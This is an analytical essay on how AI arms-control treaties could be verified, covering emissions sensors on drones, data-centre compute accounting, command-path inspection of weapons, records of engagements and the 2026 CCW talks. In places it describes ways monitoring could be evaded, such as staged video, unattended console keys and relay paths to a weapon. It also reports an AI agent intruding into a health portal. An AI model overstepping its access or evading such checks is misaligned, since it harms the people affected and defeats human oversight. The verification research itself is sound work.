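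The system then monitors the target device. It matches each new fragment of signal to the most similar entry in the dictionary and measures the difference. Because a single poor match may be chance, it averages the differences over a short period and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a set threshold. The system doesn't need a description of an attack, because it treats anything absent from the dictionary as abnormal. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a change that a treaty prohibits from one it allows.

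Khan and colleagues recorded 2,009 runs of three small programs on a circuit board, having infected 424 of the runs with malicious code. In 204 runs the code encrypted data, as ransomware does, and in 198 it sent a burst of traffic like those used to overwhelm websites. The other 22 infected runs contained small modifications to the program itself. These are the closest to a treaty violation in which an owner secretly alters approved software, but they make up only about 5 per cent of the infected runs.

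The figure "more than 99 percent" seems to come from the study's headline AUC (area under the curve) of over 99.5 per cent, which is not a detection rate. AUC is the chance that the system rates a randomly chosen infected run as more abnormal than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. A high AUC means the system separates the two groups well, but how many violations it catches and how many false alarms it raises depend on the threshold the operators set.

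Khan and colleagues also claim in their abstract 100 per cent detection with less than 1 per cent false alarms, but their detailed results vary by attack and program. The system was nearly perfect on the two cruder attacks. To catch every small modification, they had to accept false alarms in up to 1 per cent of clean runs for two of the programs and up to 12 per cent for the third.

They also tested a syringe pump, a temperature controller and a robotic arm, each run by a simple hobbyist computer. The attack on the arm added one condition to its motor-control code, which makes it fairly close to the drone case because it is a small change to a moving machine. The system caught every attack on all three devices without a false alarm, but it was tested on only 25 clean and 25 infected recordings per device. A system with a true false-alarm rate of 11 per cent would still get through 25 clean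 recordings without an alarm about one time in 20.

The system worked almost as well from three metres as from one, but when Khan and colleagues added heavy noise to the signal, the AUC fell to 67 per cent, not far above guessing. On a board running Linux, background activity made the signal less regular, so the malicious code had to be about four times as long for the system to detect it reliably.

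A military drone would be harder to monitor than any of these devices. Its dictionary would have to cover nearly everything the software normally does, and Khan and colleagues pointed out that a program with 20 nested yes-or-no choices can take more than a million paths. They left multi-core processors to future research, but the Jetson Orin has several cores and a GPU. Mittelsteadt himself listed other problems, including ageing chips, nearby power lines, radar jammers and the varied emissions of AI programs.

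None of Khan and colleagues' tests involved AI, so the following comparisons are guesses. Adding a neural network to a drone that has none might be easier to detect than the malware they tested. The network would carry out millions of operations for each image, and on the simpler board their system could detect as few as 200 extra instructions. A change in what an approved network looks for could be harder to detect, because the drone might execute nearly the same instructions with different numbers.

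Research on emissions has continued, mainly for computer security. Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues (2019) presented EMMA, a system that uses emissions to confirm that a device is running the right software. A US Air Force captain also wrote a master's thesis on the subject, *Malware Detection Using Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis* (Bergstedt, 2022).

The difficulties that matter for a treaty remain. *Multimodal Instruction Disassembly with Covariate Shift Adaptation and Real-time Implementation* (2024) notes that methods that use only a signal's overall pattern can detect malware very accurately, but still struggle with small code changes, long delays and real-time monitoring. A more detailed approach tries to recover individual instructions from the signal. This would tell inspectors more about what had changed, but it would also expose more of the code, and owners would accept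 a sensor mainly because it keeps their code private.

### Sampling and false alarms

Inspectors will rarely be able to examine every drone. Suppose an air force has 100 and has secretly put AI in 5 of them, and inspectors examine 20 at random. To find the chance that they miss all 5, imagine placing the altered drones one at a time among the 80 that nobody examines:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32.

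The inspectors therefore have about a 68 per cent chance of examining at least one altered drone. That would be enough to deter the government in the earlier example, whose threshold was 40 per cent. That conclusion assumes, though, that inspectors recognise every altered drone they examine. If they recognise only 90 per cent of them, the chance of finding a violation falls to about 64 per cent.

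For more certainty, inspectors would need a larger sample, with 45 drones giving them a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 5 altered ones. If the air force had altered only one drone, examining 20 would give them just a 20 per cent chance of picking it. Random sampling is much better at finding widespread cheating than a single hidden prototype. This limitation is acceptable if one altered drone makes no military difference.

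Sensors can cover a whole fleet, but then false alarms become a problem. Suppose an air force has 1,000 drones, 10 of them altered, and every drone carries a sensor that detects 99 per cent of alterations but raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of unaltered drones. On average, the sensors flag 9.9 of the 10 altered drones and 9.9 of the 990 unaltered ones, so half of the alarms are false.

The sensors are right 99 per cent of the time about both kinds of drone, but half of all alarms are false because compliant drones outnumber altered ones by 99 to 1. If the air force had altered nothing, the sensors would still flag about 10 drones, all of them wrongly. An inspecting state that treated each alarm as proof would regularly accuse innocent owners.

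The false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate in this example. If inspectors set the threshold low enough to catch all 10 altered drones and the false-alarm rate rose to 12 per cent, the worst figure in the IDEA study, a single round of checks would produce about 119 false alarms, and only 1 alarm in 13 would be genuine. Even at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, monthly checks of the 990 compliant drones would produce about 119 false alarms a year.

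If inspectors follow up each of the roughly 20 alarms with a second test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated errors, they will confirm about 9.8 of the altered drones on average and wrongly accuse an unaltered one only about once in ten such rounds. This result depends on the errors being unrelated. An unannounced but lawful update, for example, would change both the emissions and the hash, so checking the hash after an emissions alarm would only confirm that something had changed.

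### Declared and undeclared computing

A treaty might cap the size of training runs and require developers to test each large model for dangerous abilities before release. Inspectors in a data centre can't learn much from the chips or from the fact that the software keeps changing, because the same chips might be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and to train a new model in the afternoon. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four subgoals, two for declared activity and two for undeclared.

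For declared activity, verifiers first need to confirm that a developer produced its models and their outputs as it claims. If it reports training a model with certain code, data and number of operations, they check that the code and data produce that model. They then confirm that the model has the properties the treaty requires, for instance by checking its results on safety tests. Without both checks, a developer could submit one model for testing and release another.

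To detect undeclared activity, verifiers need to account for all the computing in the data centres they know about. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, which gives it 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. The operator declares 200,000 for running a chatbot, 60,000 for a permitted training run and 10,000 for repairs and idle time. Verifiers would want to find out how the remaining 30,000 chip-days, equivalent to 1,000 chips working all month, were used.

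A gap between the work the chips did and the work reflected in the finished model may have an innocent explanation. If part of a training run crashes and the developer repeats it, the chips do that work twice but the model reflects it only once. Baker and colleagues discuss how to account for such duplicated operations. Small percentage errors also matter more at larger sites. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an uncertainty of 5 per cent equals the full output of 5,000 chips.

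The remaining subgoal is to confirm that nobody has a hidden AI data centre, or a large collection of chips spread over many places, that could be used for violations. This is the AI version of the completeness problem that nuclear inspectors faced in Iraq.

### Six layers of evidence

In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent ways to gather this evidence, which they call layers. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, and that combining layers would compensate for the weaknesses of each.

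| Layer | What it observes | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips keep of their own activity | Some versions were already common in cybersecurity, but using them between rival states raised unsolved technical and security problems |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Inspectors could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest needed redesigned hardware |
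| Analog sensors | Physical signals such as power use, for comparison with declared work | Inspectors could add them to existing chips, but the analysis was unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and are willing to report | Nearly ready to use, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | Employees' accounts and any inconsistencies between them | Simple and with precedents, but with uncertain effectiveness |
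| National intelligence | Information from human sources, intercepted signals and computer networks | Already in use for other purposes, but hard for third countries to check |

Records kept by the chips themselves could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because they come from where the computing happens. But verifiers would have to trust that the chip does what its designers say and contains nothing extra, even though the manufacturer may be in a rival country. Scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design is an open research problem. Owners might also have to replace older chips that aren't secure enough.

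Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. A network tap, a device that both sides have examined, would copy this traffic and check it against the declared work. Engineers still need to show that the traffic alone can establish that the chips did *only* what the operator declared.

Analog sensors can help estimate how much computing took place but can't show what it was for, so Baker and colleagues combine them with a check on the declared work. Verifiers would repeat parts of that work on a small group of chips that both sides have secured. During training, for example, a developer could save regular snapshots of its model. The verifiers would start from one snapshot, run the declared code on the declared data and check whether they get the next snapshot.

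Verifiers wouldn't have to repeat the whole training run, which could take another large data centre. If a developer misreports 5 of 100 stretches of training and verifiers repeat 20 at random, the verifiers have about a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 5. Different chips can produce slightly different results for the same calculation, so verifiers must allow enough tolerance for honest developers to pass the check, but not so much that it misses real discrepancies.

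The three layers that rely on people need no new technology and can help with all four subgoals, including the search for hidden data centres. A large AI project employs many people, any of whom might report a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview. How well this works depends on how many employees know about the violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might one day improve interviews, but warn that governments could abuse it.

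The six layers are probably not fully independent. Network taps and analog sensors would both send their data to secured chips for analysis, so a flaw in those chips could undermine both layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the same employees, so a small, loyal team could defeat both. Two independent methods that each miss 20 per cent of violations would together miss only 4 per cent, but they would still miss 20 per cent if the same flaw caused every miss.

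Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation or concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve the use of any tool that can also shut chips down.

### How far the data-centre tools have been tested

In 2025, there was less evidence for these tools than the detailed proposals might suggest. Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, and released their study as a working paper before formal peer review. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but wrote that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". They also wrote that a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and external-device layers until research had made substantial progress.

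Related work on power signals shows that a promising sensor can be harder to use outside the laboratory. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (January 2026) discusses using a device's power consumption to check that it is running authorised firmware, the basic software that controls its hardware. The paper notes that in realistic screening the reference data may be missing or incomplete, which limits how well the results generalise. Power sensors in a data centre would face a similar difficulty, because verifiers would have to predict how much power a declared training run should use on a particular set of chips, perhaps for a model design that nobody outside the company has seen.

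Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for "red teaming", in which experts try to defeat a system in order to find its flaws. A useful trial would test whether sensors still work when someone is trying to evade them. As in the test with altered drones suggested earlier, one team could hide ten rule-breaking jobs among a hundred in a working data centre, and the organisers would publish the verifiers' misses and false alarms. They would need to repeat the trial as chips and training methods changed, since a good result on one generation of hardware might not hold for the next.

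## Detecting illicit AI control over a system

An inspector who finds AI in a drone still doesn't know what the AI can do there. Suppose a treaty permits AI navigation but allows only humans to fire weapons, and two armed drones carry the same navigation program on the same chip. In one drone the program can only steer, while in the other a cable also connects it to the weapon release, which breaks the treaty. A search for AI would give the same result for both drones.

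Such a search also misses a drone that has no AI on board but receives commands from an AI elsewhere. To detect illicit control, inspectors have to trace those commands to their source.

### Verification zones and quarantine zones

Mittelsteadt writes that many experts used to think inspectors would need access to all of a machine's software to establish what its AI controlled, because any unread file might hide a program that fires the weapon. Few militaries would allow such access. Inspectors might not understand the code anyway, since machine learning produces programs that even good engineers can't decipher.

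He gets around this by treating the drone as a collection of subsystems that an operating system coordinates, such as sensors, communications, navigation and firing. If a rule concerns one critical function, such as the use of force, inspectors can start with the subsystem that performs that function and ask where its instructions come from.

States would agree in advance which subsystems to open to inspectors, who could examine the code or hardware. Mittelsteadt calls these subsystems verification zones and the closed ones quarantine zones. A drone's fuel management, for example, has little to do with who fires the weapon, so the drone's owner could keep it secret. In return, inspectors would presume that every quarantine zone contains AI or is controlled by it.

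An air force can therefore keep a subsystem secret without proving anything about it, provided the subsystem can't send commands to the drone's weapon. If it can, the drone fails the inspection. For example, a closed targeting computer from 1985 that can give the command to fire almost certainly contains no modern AI, but inspectors can't confirm that from outside. Failing means only that inspectors can't certify the drone, so it would be wrong to announce that the state had cheated.

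Mittelsteadt expects states to keep their most secret technology out of any subsystem they know they will have to open, and to look for a military edge elsewhere. They could also agree on standard labels for components and require engineers to explain the code in comments. Existing drones would be hard to divide this way because their subsystems are so interconnected, so he thinks the changes would have to come gradually, as militaries develop new systems. He points out that disarmament often takes a long time. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and in 2021 was still destroying its stockpile, with the aim of finishing by 2023.

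### Checkpoints

The simplest way to isolate a verification zone is an air gap, which means that no wire or radio connects the zone to the subsystems that inspectors distrust. But a drone's weapon has to receive commands from outside its zone, so Mittelsteadt proposes checkpoints, which are interfaces between a verification zone and everything else. A checkpoint confirms who sent each command and passes on only those that the sender has permission to give. Its code could be short enough for an inspector to understand, although sending every command through one place might slow the drone down.

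Some checkpoints, which Mittelsteadt calls "centaur checkpoints", would give different senders different permissions. For example, a navigation AI might be allowed to send the weapon a target's coordinates but not the command to fire.

In that example, the AI could still choose the target. Suppose the operator sees a tank on the screen and presses the button, but the AI sends the coordinates of a lorry 200 metres away. The checkpoint has worked as designed, yet the human chose only when to attack. A stricter checkpoint would accept the command to fire only with the coordinates the operator approved, and would reject any later change to them. This would work for a building, but a moving tank is harder because something has to keep updating its position after the operator has approved the attack. The treaty would have to specify how much of that updating an AI may do.

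The operating system is a bigger problem because it can normally alter the programs that run under it, including a software checkpoint. Mittelsteadt thinks states are unlikely to open the operating system to inspectors and would leave it as a "black box". By his own presumption, inspectors must assume it contains AI, so they couldn't rely on a checkpoint that it could rewrite.

A checkpoint on its own small chip, with a separate wire to the weapon, would avoid this. Inspectors could hash its software and later check whether anyone had changed it. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre mention the more secure option of storing code that nobody should alter in read-only memory or building it into a specialised chip. To cheat, the owner would then have to replace a part, which inspectors could seal or photograph.

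### Tracing the command to fire

Inspectors could apply the test by drawing a diagram with a box for each person and subsystem and an arrow wherever one can send another a command. A critical function passes if every command path to it starts from a human or from an inspected source that contains no AI. A path can start at any box that can produce a command itself. If an operator gives orders to an AI and the AI gives orders to the weapon, one path still starts at the AI.

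Inspectors would work backwards from the weapon release. They would mark everything that can command it, then everything that can command what they had just marked, and continue until they found nothing new. If they reached an AI or a closed subsystem, the weapon release would fail the inspection.

Take a drone with a camera, a navigation AI, a radio link, a weapon release and an operator's console on the ground:

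| Link | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Camera → navigation AI | Images |
| Navigation AI → motors | Steering commands |
| Camera → radio link → operator console | Video |
| Operator console → radio link → weapon release | The command to fire |

Inspectors trace control of the weapon release back to the radio link, then the console, then the operator. They have opened the radio and the console, found no AI in either, and confirmed that the radio keeps outgoing video separate from incoming commands. The navigation AI controls the motors, as the treaty allows, but has no path to the weapon, so the drone passes inspection.

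Suppose engineers connect the navigation AI to the weapon release so that it can drop the payload at exactly the right moment. The drone fails verification as soon as they install this connection, even if the AI never uses it. Inspectors can determine this without reading any of the AI's code.

A less obvious change would be to connect the navigation AI to the radio link so that it can report the drone's position. This is harmless if the radio only sends the reports to the ground. If the radio also relays messages between subsystems on board, the AI can reach the weapon through the radio. Inspectors who checked only for a direct cable would miss this connection.

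Military radios often contain secret encryption equipment, so an air force may want to keep this one closed to inspectors. The drone would then fail verification, because an AI hidden in the radio might forge a command to fire. To solve this, the console could attach a digital signature to each command, a code that only the console's secret key can produce, and a checkpoint at the weapon would verify it. The radio could still delay or block a genuine command but couldn't forge one. Each command would also need a serial number and an expiry time, so that the radio couldn't store a genuine command and resend it later.

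How strict the test should be depends on the treaty's wording. Suppose a drone's weapon fires only if the operator consents and the AI sends a timing signal. The AI then has a command path to the weapon but can't fire it alone. The drone breaches a treaty that bars AI from commanding weapon release, but complies with one that only bars firing without human consent. To check the second rule, inspectors would remove the human from the diagram and see whether the weapon could still fire.

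### Command and influence

An AI can influence an attack without sending anything to the weapon. If an operator approves every target within two seconds of the AI suggesting it, as in the earlier example, the drone passes the check because the command path starts with a human, but the AI may have made the real decision.

An AI controls a machine when its commands make the machine act, and influences it when it changes what somebody else commands. It seems best to keep influence out of the definition of illicit control, because almost everything on an operator's screen affects the decision to fire, including maps and weather forecasts. A rule against all AI influence would prohibit even a program that sharpens the picture. A treaty that aims to protect human judgement needs a separate rule for influence, with its own evidence.

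The physicists Gubrud and Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. They were dissatisfied with a US Department of Defense directive that required a human operator to "select" the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive defined selection as determining that a target is to be engaged. Gubrud and Altmann asked whether an operator with only one group of possible targets on the screen could meet this requirement by saying "Go".

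Under their own standard, a commander would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh the military aim against the likely harm, without relying on a machine's assessment or machine-processed data. A commander who lacked this information would have to hold fire. The operator would have to take one unmistakable action to start the attack, and another to select the target if it was at all ambiguous.

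Read literally, the ban on processed data would rule out most modern equipment, since a thermal camera has to process its signal to produce a picture. But inspectors could check some of the standard by examining whether the console shows plain video next to the AI's recommendation, requires separate actions for selecting and firing, and enforces a minimum delay between them.

Records of past approvals would also help. An operator who accepted 500 recommendations out of 500, most of them within two seconds, probably wasn't exercising much judgement, although the AI may have been right each time. Trainers could test which explanation is correct by adding 20 deliberately wrong recommendations to the operator's queue. If the operator approved 17 of them, the human check would be close to worthless, and inspecting the drone's wiring would not reveal this.

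### A simple program that fires

If a motion detector and a few lines of code replaced the AI and fired the weapon at anything larger than a car within 100 metres, inspectors could read the program in a minute and confirm that it isn't AI. The weapon would pass a test for AI control alone, and Mittelsteadt's definition of a verification mechanism doesn't cover it.

A weapon that a crude program can fire without a human breaks a rule that reserves firing for humans, because the weapon still fires when inspectors remove the human from the system diagram. Negotiators therefore have to decide whether they object to AI making the decision to fire or to nobody making it. A crude program may well be more dangerous than AI because it can't tell a tank from an ambulance.

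A ban on all automatic firing would cover devices that armies have used for decades. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that a treaty could classify proximity fuses, mines and heat-seeking missiles as "automatic" rather than autonomous, and list them as exclusions. Alternatively, it could distinguish the two by a technical measure of complexity. The list looks easier to verify, because an inspector can recognise a heat-seeking missile, whereas two governments could argue for years about a complexity score. However, the list would need regular updating.

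They would also exempt some systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells when people can't react in time. An exempt system would have to protect a place or vehicle with people in it, work under human supervision and never attack people. It should also wait for a human decision until safety requires it to fire. That condition would be difficult to check from a diagram, because it depends on how long the software waits in each situation.

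### The far end of the radio link

The diagram of the example drone included the operator's console because inspectors had seen the console. Often they would have only the drone to inspect. They could trace the command to fire from the weapon release back to the antenna, but the path continues to a ground station that might be hundreds of kilometres away, where the operator might be a program rather than a person.

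When a treaty permits remote control, inspectors can't simply assume that a drone's commands come from an AI or from a human, because neither assumption works well. If they treat everything beyond the antenna as a quarantine zone, every remotely operated drone fails inspection, including those with a careful human operator, but if they assume that the sender is human, they miss any drone that an AI flies from the ground.

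The verification zone therefore has to extend to the control consoles on the ground. States could register their consoles and open them to inspectors, and each weapon could accept only commands signed by a registered console. This would be a large undertaking because one country may have many consoles, and *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) puts the number of countries with armed uncrewed aircraft at around 40.

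A signature identifies the console but not who operated it, so a soldier could leave the key in the console and let a program operate it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. They suggest physical keys that carry the identity codes of the operator and the commander, and a camera that films the operator's hands on the controls. These measures would make forgery take more work, but they wouldn't help if an AI influenced the system by giving instructions to the person at the controls.

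### An AI agent in another state's computers

The cases so far assume that the inspected state built every command path itself. An AI intruder creates a path that the owner did not build, perhaps by using a stolen password or a software flaw. In 2026, for example, a company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, entered an Australian health portal.

If such an agent can only read pages, it has access to the system but no control. If it can change records or run programs, it can command the system, and that ability counts as control under the path test even if the agent never uses it. The control is illicit only if someone has broken a rule. National laws on computer intrusion may apply, but no arms treaty appears to reserve control of a health portal for humans.

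Inspectors normally examine the system whose owner may have broken the rule, but here the system's owner is the victim. If a treaty required governments to prevent such intrusions, the state responsible for the company would be inspected. Inspectors would want the agent's records from the company and the access logs from the portal. Inspecting the portal beforehand would have shown only the paths that its owner intended. A channel for reporting AI incidents, such as the one the United States and China are setting up, would let governments discuss a case like this, but they would still need the logs to establish what happened.

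Drones face the same risk, because an AI that can break into a checkpoint could reach the weapon through it. Inspections could make such a break-in more likely. Mittelsteadt accepts that greater transparency brings greater cyber risk and asks states to weigh it against the benefits. An inspector who studies how a checkpoint recognises a genuine command may learn how to jam or imitate one. Good digital signatures reduce this danger, because they stay secure even if the method is public, as long as the key is secret. They don't protect against a programming error that an inspector notices and reports only to their own government.

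### Records of each engagement

The path test examines what a weapon can do, so a drone whose AI can fire fails even if a human has made every decision in its history. Gubrud and Altmann would also ban weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, but they doubted that inspectors could check this capability directly. They called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option, and expected states to refuse such intrusive searches. They noted that if a weapon can already find, track and prioritise targets, making it fully autonomous might take no more than a software switch.

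Mittelsteadt's zones partly solve the problem, because inspectors don't have to search all the software if they can show that none of it can control the weapon. This works for a drone with a separate checkpoint. But if one computer flies the drone, recognises targets and fires, there is nothing to isolate, and Gubrud and Altmann's doubts seem justified.

Gubrud and Altmann proposed collecting proof of human control after each attack. The operator's console would save the video and data the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands, the commands the console received, and the identity codes of the operator and commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box" attached to the console, whose hardware and software anyone may examine, would compute a hash of the record and store it with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call this combination of hash and time a "use of force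 identifier".

Inspectors from the treaty's organisation would visit periodically to download the identifiers and check that the boxes still worked. Anyone who stole the identifiers would learn nothing about the attacks. If someone later had good reason to suspect that a weapon had acted alone, the organisation could ask the state for its record of that attack and hash it again to check whether anyone had edited it.

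A second glass box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired. If the console issued the human command at 14:03:10, that command could have caused a shot at 14:03:12 but not one at 14:03:08. The console's box would also transmit its identifier to the weapon's box right after the command, which would show that the two were in contact at the time.

This order of events is necessary for human control but doesn't prove it, since an AI might have been about to fire at 14:03:12 anyway. The two clocks also have to agree closely, because an error of three seconds would make the second case look like the first. A matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the record since the box sealed it. If the state fed staged video into the console during the attack, the box would seal that video and the hash would still match.

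A state could also keep unregistered drones without glass boxes, and an investigator with only a few fragments might be unable to tell which drone had attacked. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own box, though the box on the console survives. If a drone keeps following a target after losing its radio link, the last human command may come well before the strike. The record could then show that an operator chose a target, but not that the drone hit it.

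Gubrud and Altmann's shorter statement, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, presents such after-the-fact proof mainly as a deterrent. They combine it with routine inspections and national intelligence, which they expect to reveal any prohibited activity large enough to threaten another state's strategic security. One reason, given in their longer paper, is that powerful autonomous weapons would probably need a lot of testing in autonomous mode, which is hard to hide. That was a reasonable expectation in 2013 for large, expensive systems, but a small drone that gets its autonomy from a cheap module and a software update may need much less testing.

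Records and path inspections would work better together. Inspectors can examine a drone's wiring before anyone fires it, and records can show how its owner used it between visits. A state's reasons for accepting records also differ from its reasons for accepting inspections. Records reveal nothing unless an attack is in dispute, and they let a compliant state refute a false accusation.

### Rules that outsiders can check

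Both approaches require access to military equipment. Lamberth and Scharre consider how states might write rules that require less access. The main difficulty they see is that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one. They discuss four options.

Their first is intrusive inspection, which they consider weak if the owner can update the software after inspectors leave. Continuous monitoring might detect the update, but it could also raise false alarms. If an air force installed an innocent improvement on the eve of a conflict, the alert might convince a rival that the air force was breaking the treaty.

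Another option is to regulate physical features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, range and payload. States that worry about swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they contain AI. Lamberth and Scharre compare this with Cold War treaties that restricted whole classes of missiles because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Gubrud and Altmann similarly argued that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify because most such vehicles have no room for a crew. A rule like this makes the command-path test unnecessary, but states would have to give up drones with human operators as well, and few armies that depend on them would agree.

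States could also regulate behaviour. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous naval vessels should act near other ships, including how an armed one should signal that it is about to escalate. Other navies could watch for violations, regardless of the algorithm behind the behaviour. But behaviour is weak evidence of whether an AI is in control. A vessel that keeps its distance may have a human captain or a well-programmed AI, and a software update could quickly change its conduct.

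The last option, restricting computing hardware, may help with large models but does little for the control of weapons. Lamberth and Scharre point out that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. Inspectors also cannot tell from access to chips whether a navigation program has a path to the weapon release.

Negotiators also have historical reasons to prefer simple rules. Lamberth and Scharre found that, in wartime, states have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Rules that a state can break by accident are also fragile. In 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides' restraint over bombing cities collapsed. An update that accidentally gives a drone's AI access to the drone's weapon could have a similar effect if the first sign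 of the error is an attack that nobody ordered.

### The expert group's elements of 2026

The experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide some of these questions when they agreed on elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons. They adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Two months later, the review conference gave them two more years to work on the subject.

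The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) uses capability to decide which weapons its elements cover. It characterises an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On the last day, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair put on record that the words "is capable of" govern the characterisation. A weapon's main function and its designers' intentions are irrelevant, and the group considered proposals based on them but didn't adopt them.

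This fits the path test fairly well, because an unused link from an AI to the weapon release still counts as a capability. It also covers the motion detector, since the December characterisation doesn't mention AI. The chair also explained when humans have chosen the target. If the people planning an attack identify a particular formation of vehicles themselves, they have determined a specific group of targets. If they give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which objects fit, the weapon is selecting the targets.

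The adopted text is less definite on human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text restricts systems that can't comply with international law and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. But the campaign group also writes that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which no longer refers to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

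Traceability matters most for verification. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep the July draft's requirement that the operation of these weapons be traceable. That requirement could have given inspectors a basis for requesting records like those that Gubrud and Altmann proposed. The ICRC also warned against losing the detail of the draft's four specific measures for putting human judgement and control into practice.

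Parts of it survived in some form. The group's Dutch chair presented the report a week later, at the preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the elements specify how people exercise control and judgement, and he also listed prohibitions, measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability. Neither he nor Human Rights Watch mentioned a procedure for one state to verify another's compliance.

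States could also dispute what the wording requires. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record its understanding that the references to control set no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control throughout a weapon's use. It added that the text doesn't rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised in advance. A state that took the same view could argue that a commander who approves a drone's search area in the morning is still in control when it fires in the afternoon. The drone would fail the path test, because the command to fire starts at the AI.

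Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide on the specific forms and methods of human control. Inspectors could hardly verify such a rule, since every state would set its own test. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. The elements don't provide for inspections, but states might raise the same objection to verification zones, which depend on showing inspectors some code. Checkpoints on separate hardware might be easier to accept, since their code can be short and need not contain secrets.

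The chair made a related concession on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates that the revised draft no longer required states to ensure that people understand how these weapons work and what effects they may have, because that was hard to guarantee. It required only that people *can* understand them. The change makes legal sense, but a verifier would find either version hard to test. A verifier could much more easily check whether an AI has a command path to a weapon, and the group could still include that question in the instrument it is developing.

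### Human control of nuclear weapons

The rule that most people would want to verify, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, may be the hardest to check. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain this control in Lima on 16 November 2024, but their statement was a political commitment without definitions, declarations or inspections.

Inspectors could in principle apply the path test to a missile by tracing every command path back from the launch mechanism and looking for an AI, but no nuclear power would allow this. The paths that carry a launch order are among its most valuable secrets, because an enemy that knew them could try to cut them or send a false order. If the owner closed all these paths to inspectors, every missile would fail the test under the presumption about quarantine zones, and inspectors would not learn whether any path led to an AI.

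Lamberth and Scharre used the case of nuclear command and control to show the limits of rules about behaviour. An adversary probably couldn't tell whether a state was following restrictions on AI's role there. A missile on alert looks the same from a satellite whether a human or an AI can launch it, and governments can't wait until after a launch to examine the records.

The statement also covers only the decision itself, not AI's influence on it. Suppose an AI analyses radar data and predicts that missiles will land in eight minutes, and a president orders a launch in response. If no AI has a command path to the weapons, both governments could say that a human was in control, yet a false warning from that AI could start a nuclear war. The wording also leaves open whether a president could authorise in advance a system that launches automatically if the capital is destroyed, since a human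 would have made a decision, possibly years earlier.

A rule about hardware might be easier to check than one about decisions. The two countries could agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines, but inspectors would have to find out which ones carried them. Lamberth and Scharre's reasoning about missiles suggests that a ban on building any uncrewed craft large enough to carry nuclear weapons would be simpler to verify, though it would be much harder to negotiate. Inspectors checking either rule would still not learn what software sits between the early-warning radars and the people who decide.

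## How much evidence is enough to judge compliance

Mittelsteadt defines verification as "determining" whether AI complies with a treaty, but no inspection can do this with certainty. A random sample can miss a single altered drone, and a state can stage a video that seems to show human control. Governments that want a treaty therefore have to decide how much doubt to accept.

### Nitze's standard

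Paul Nitze's standard, which Mittelsteadt adopted, requires verifiers to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator its benefit. A system can miss minor violations and still meet this standard. It fails if it misses a significant violation or finds one too late, or if nobody can respond effectively.

Significance is the hardest of these to define. A developer that trains a model with 3 per cent more computation than a cap allows has broken the rule, but has probably gained nothing that a rival government needs to fear. The British Admiralty took a similar view of warships between the world wars. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes its assessment that a large excess in tonnage "would be readily detected" without inspectors. Spies would miss small excesses, but these seemed to matter little.

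How much a hidden violation matters also depends on the limit a treaty sets. Coe and Vaynman point out that a treaty allowing a technically capable state 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing none, because cheating would shift the balance of power more under a total ban. This makes total bans less appealing, because inspectors have to be able to find a single missile.

Small breaches can add up. In *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, warned of "incremental violations" that could alter the military balance. Under an AI treaty, a state might train a forbidden model in ten stages at ten companies, with each stage too small to raise concern. Verifiers would need a rule for when separate pieces of work count as one training run.

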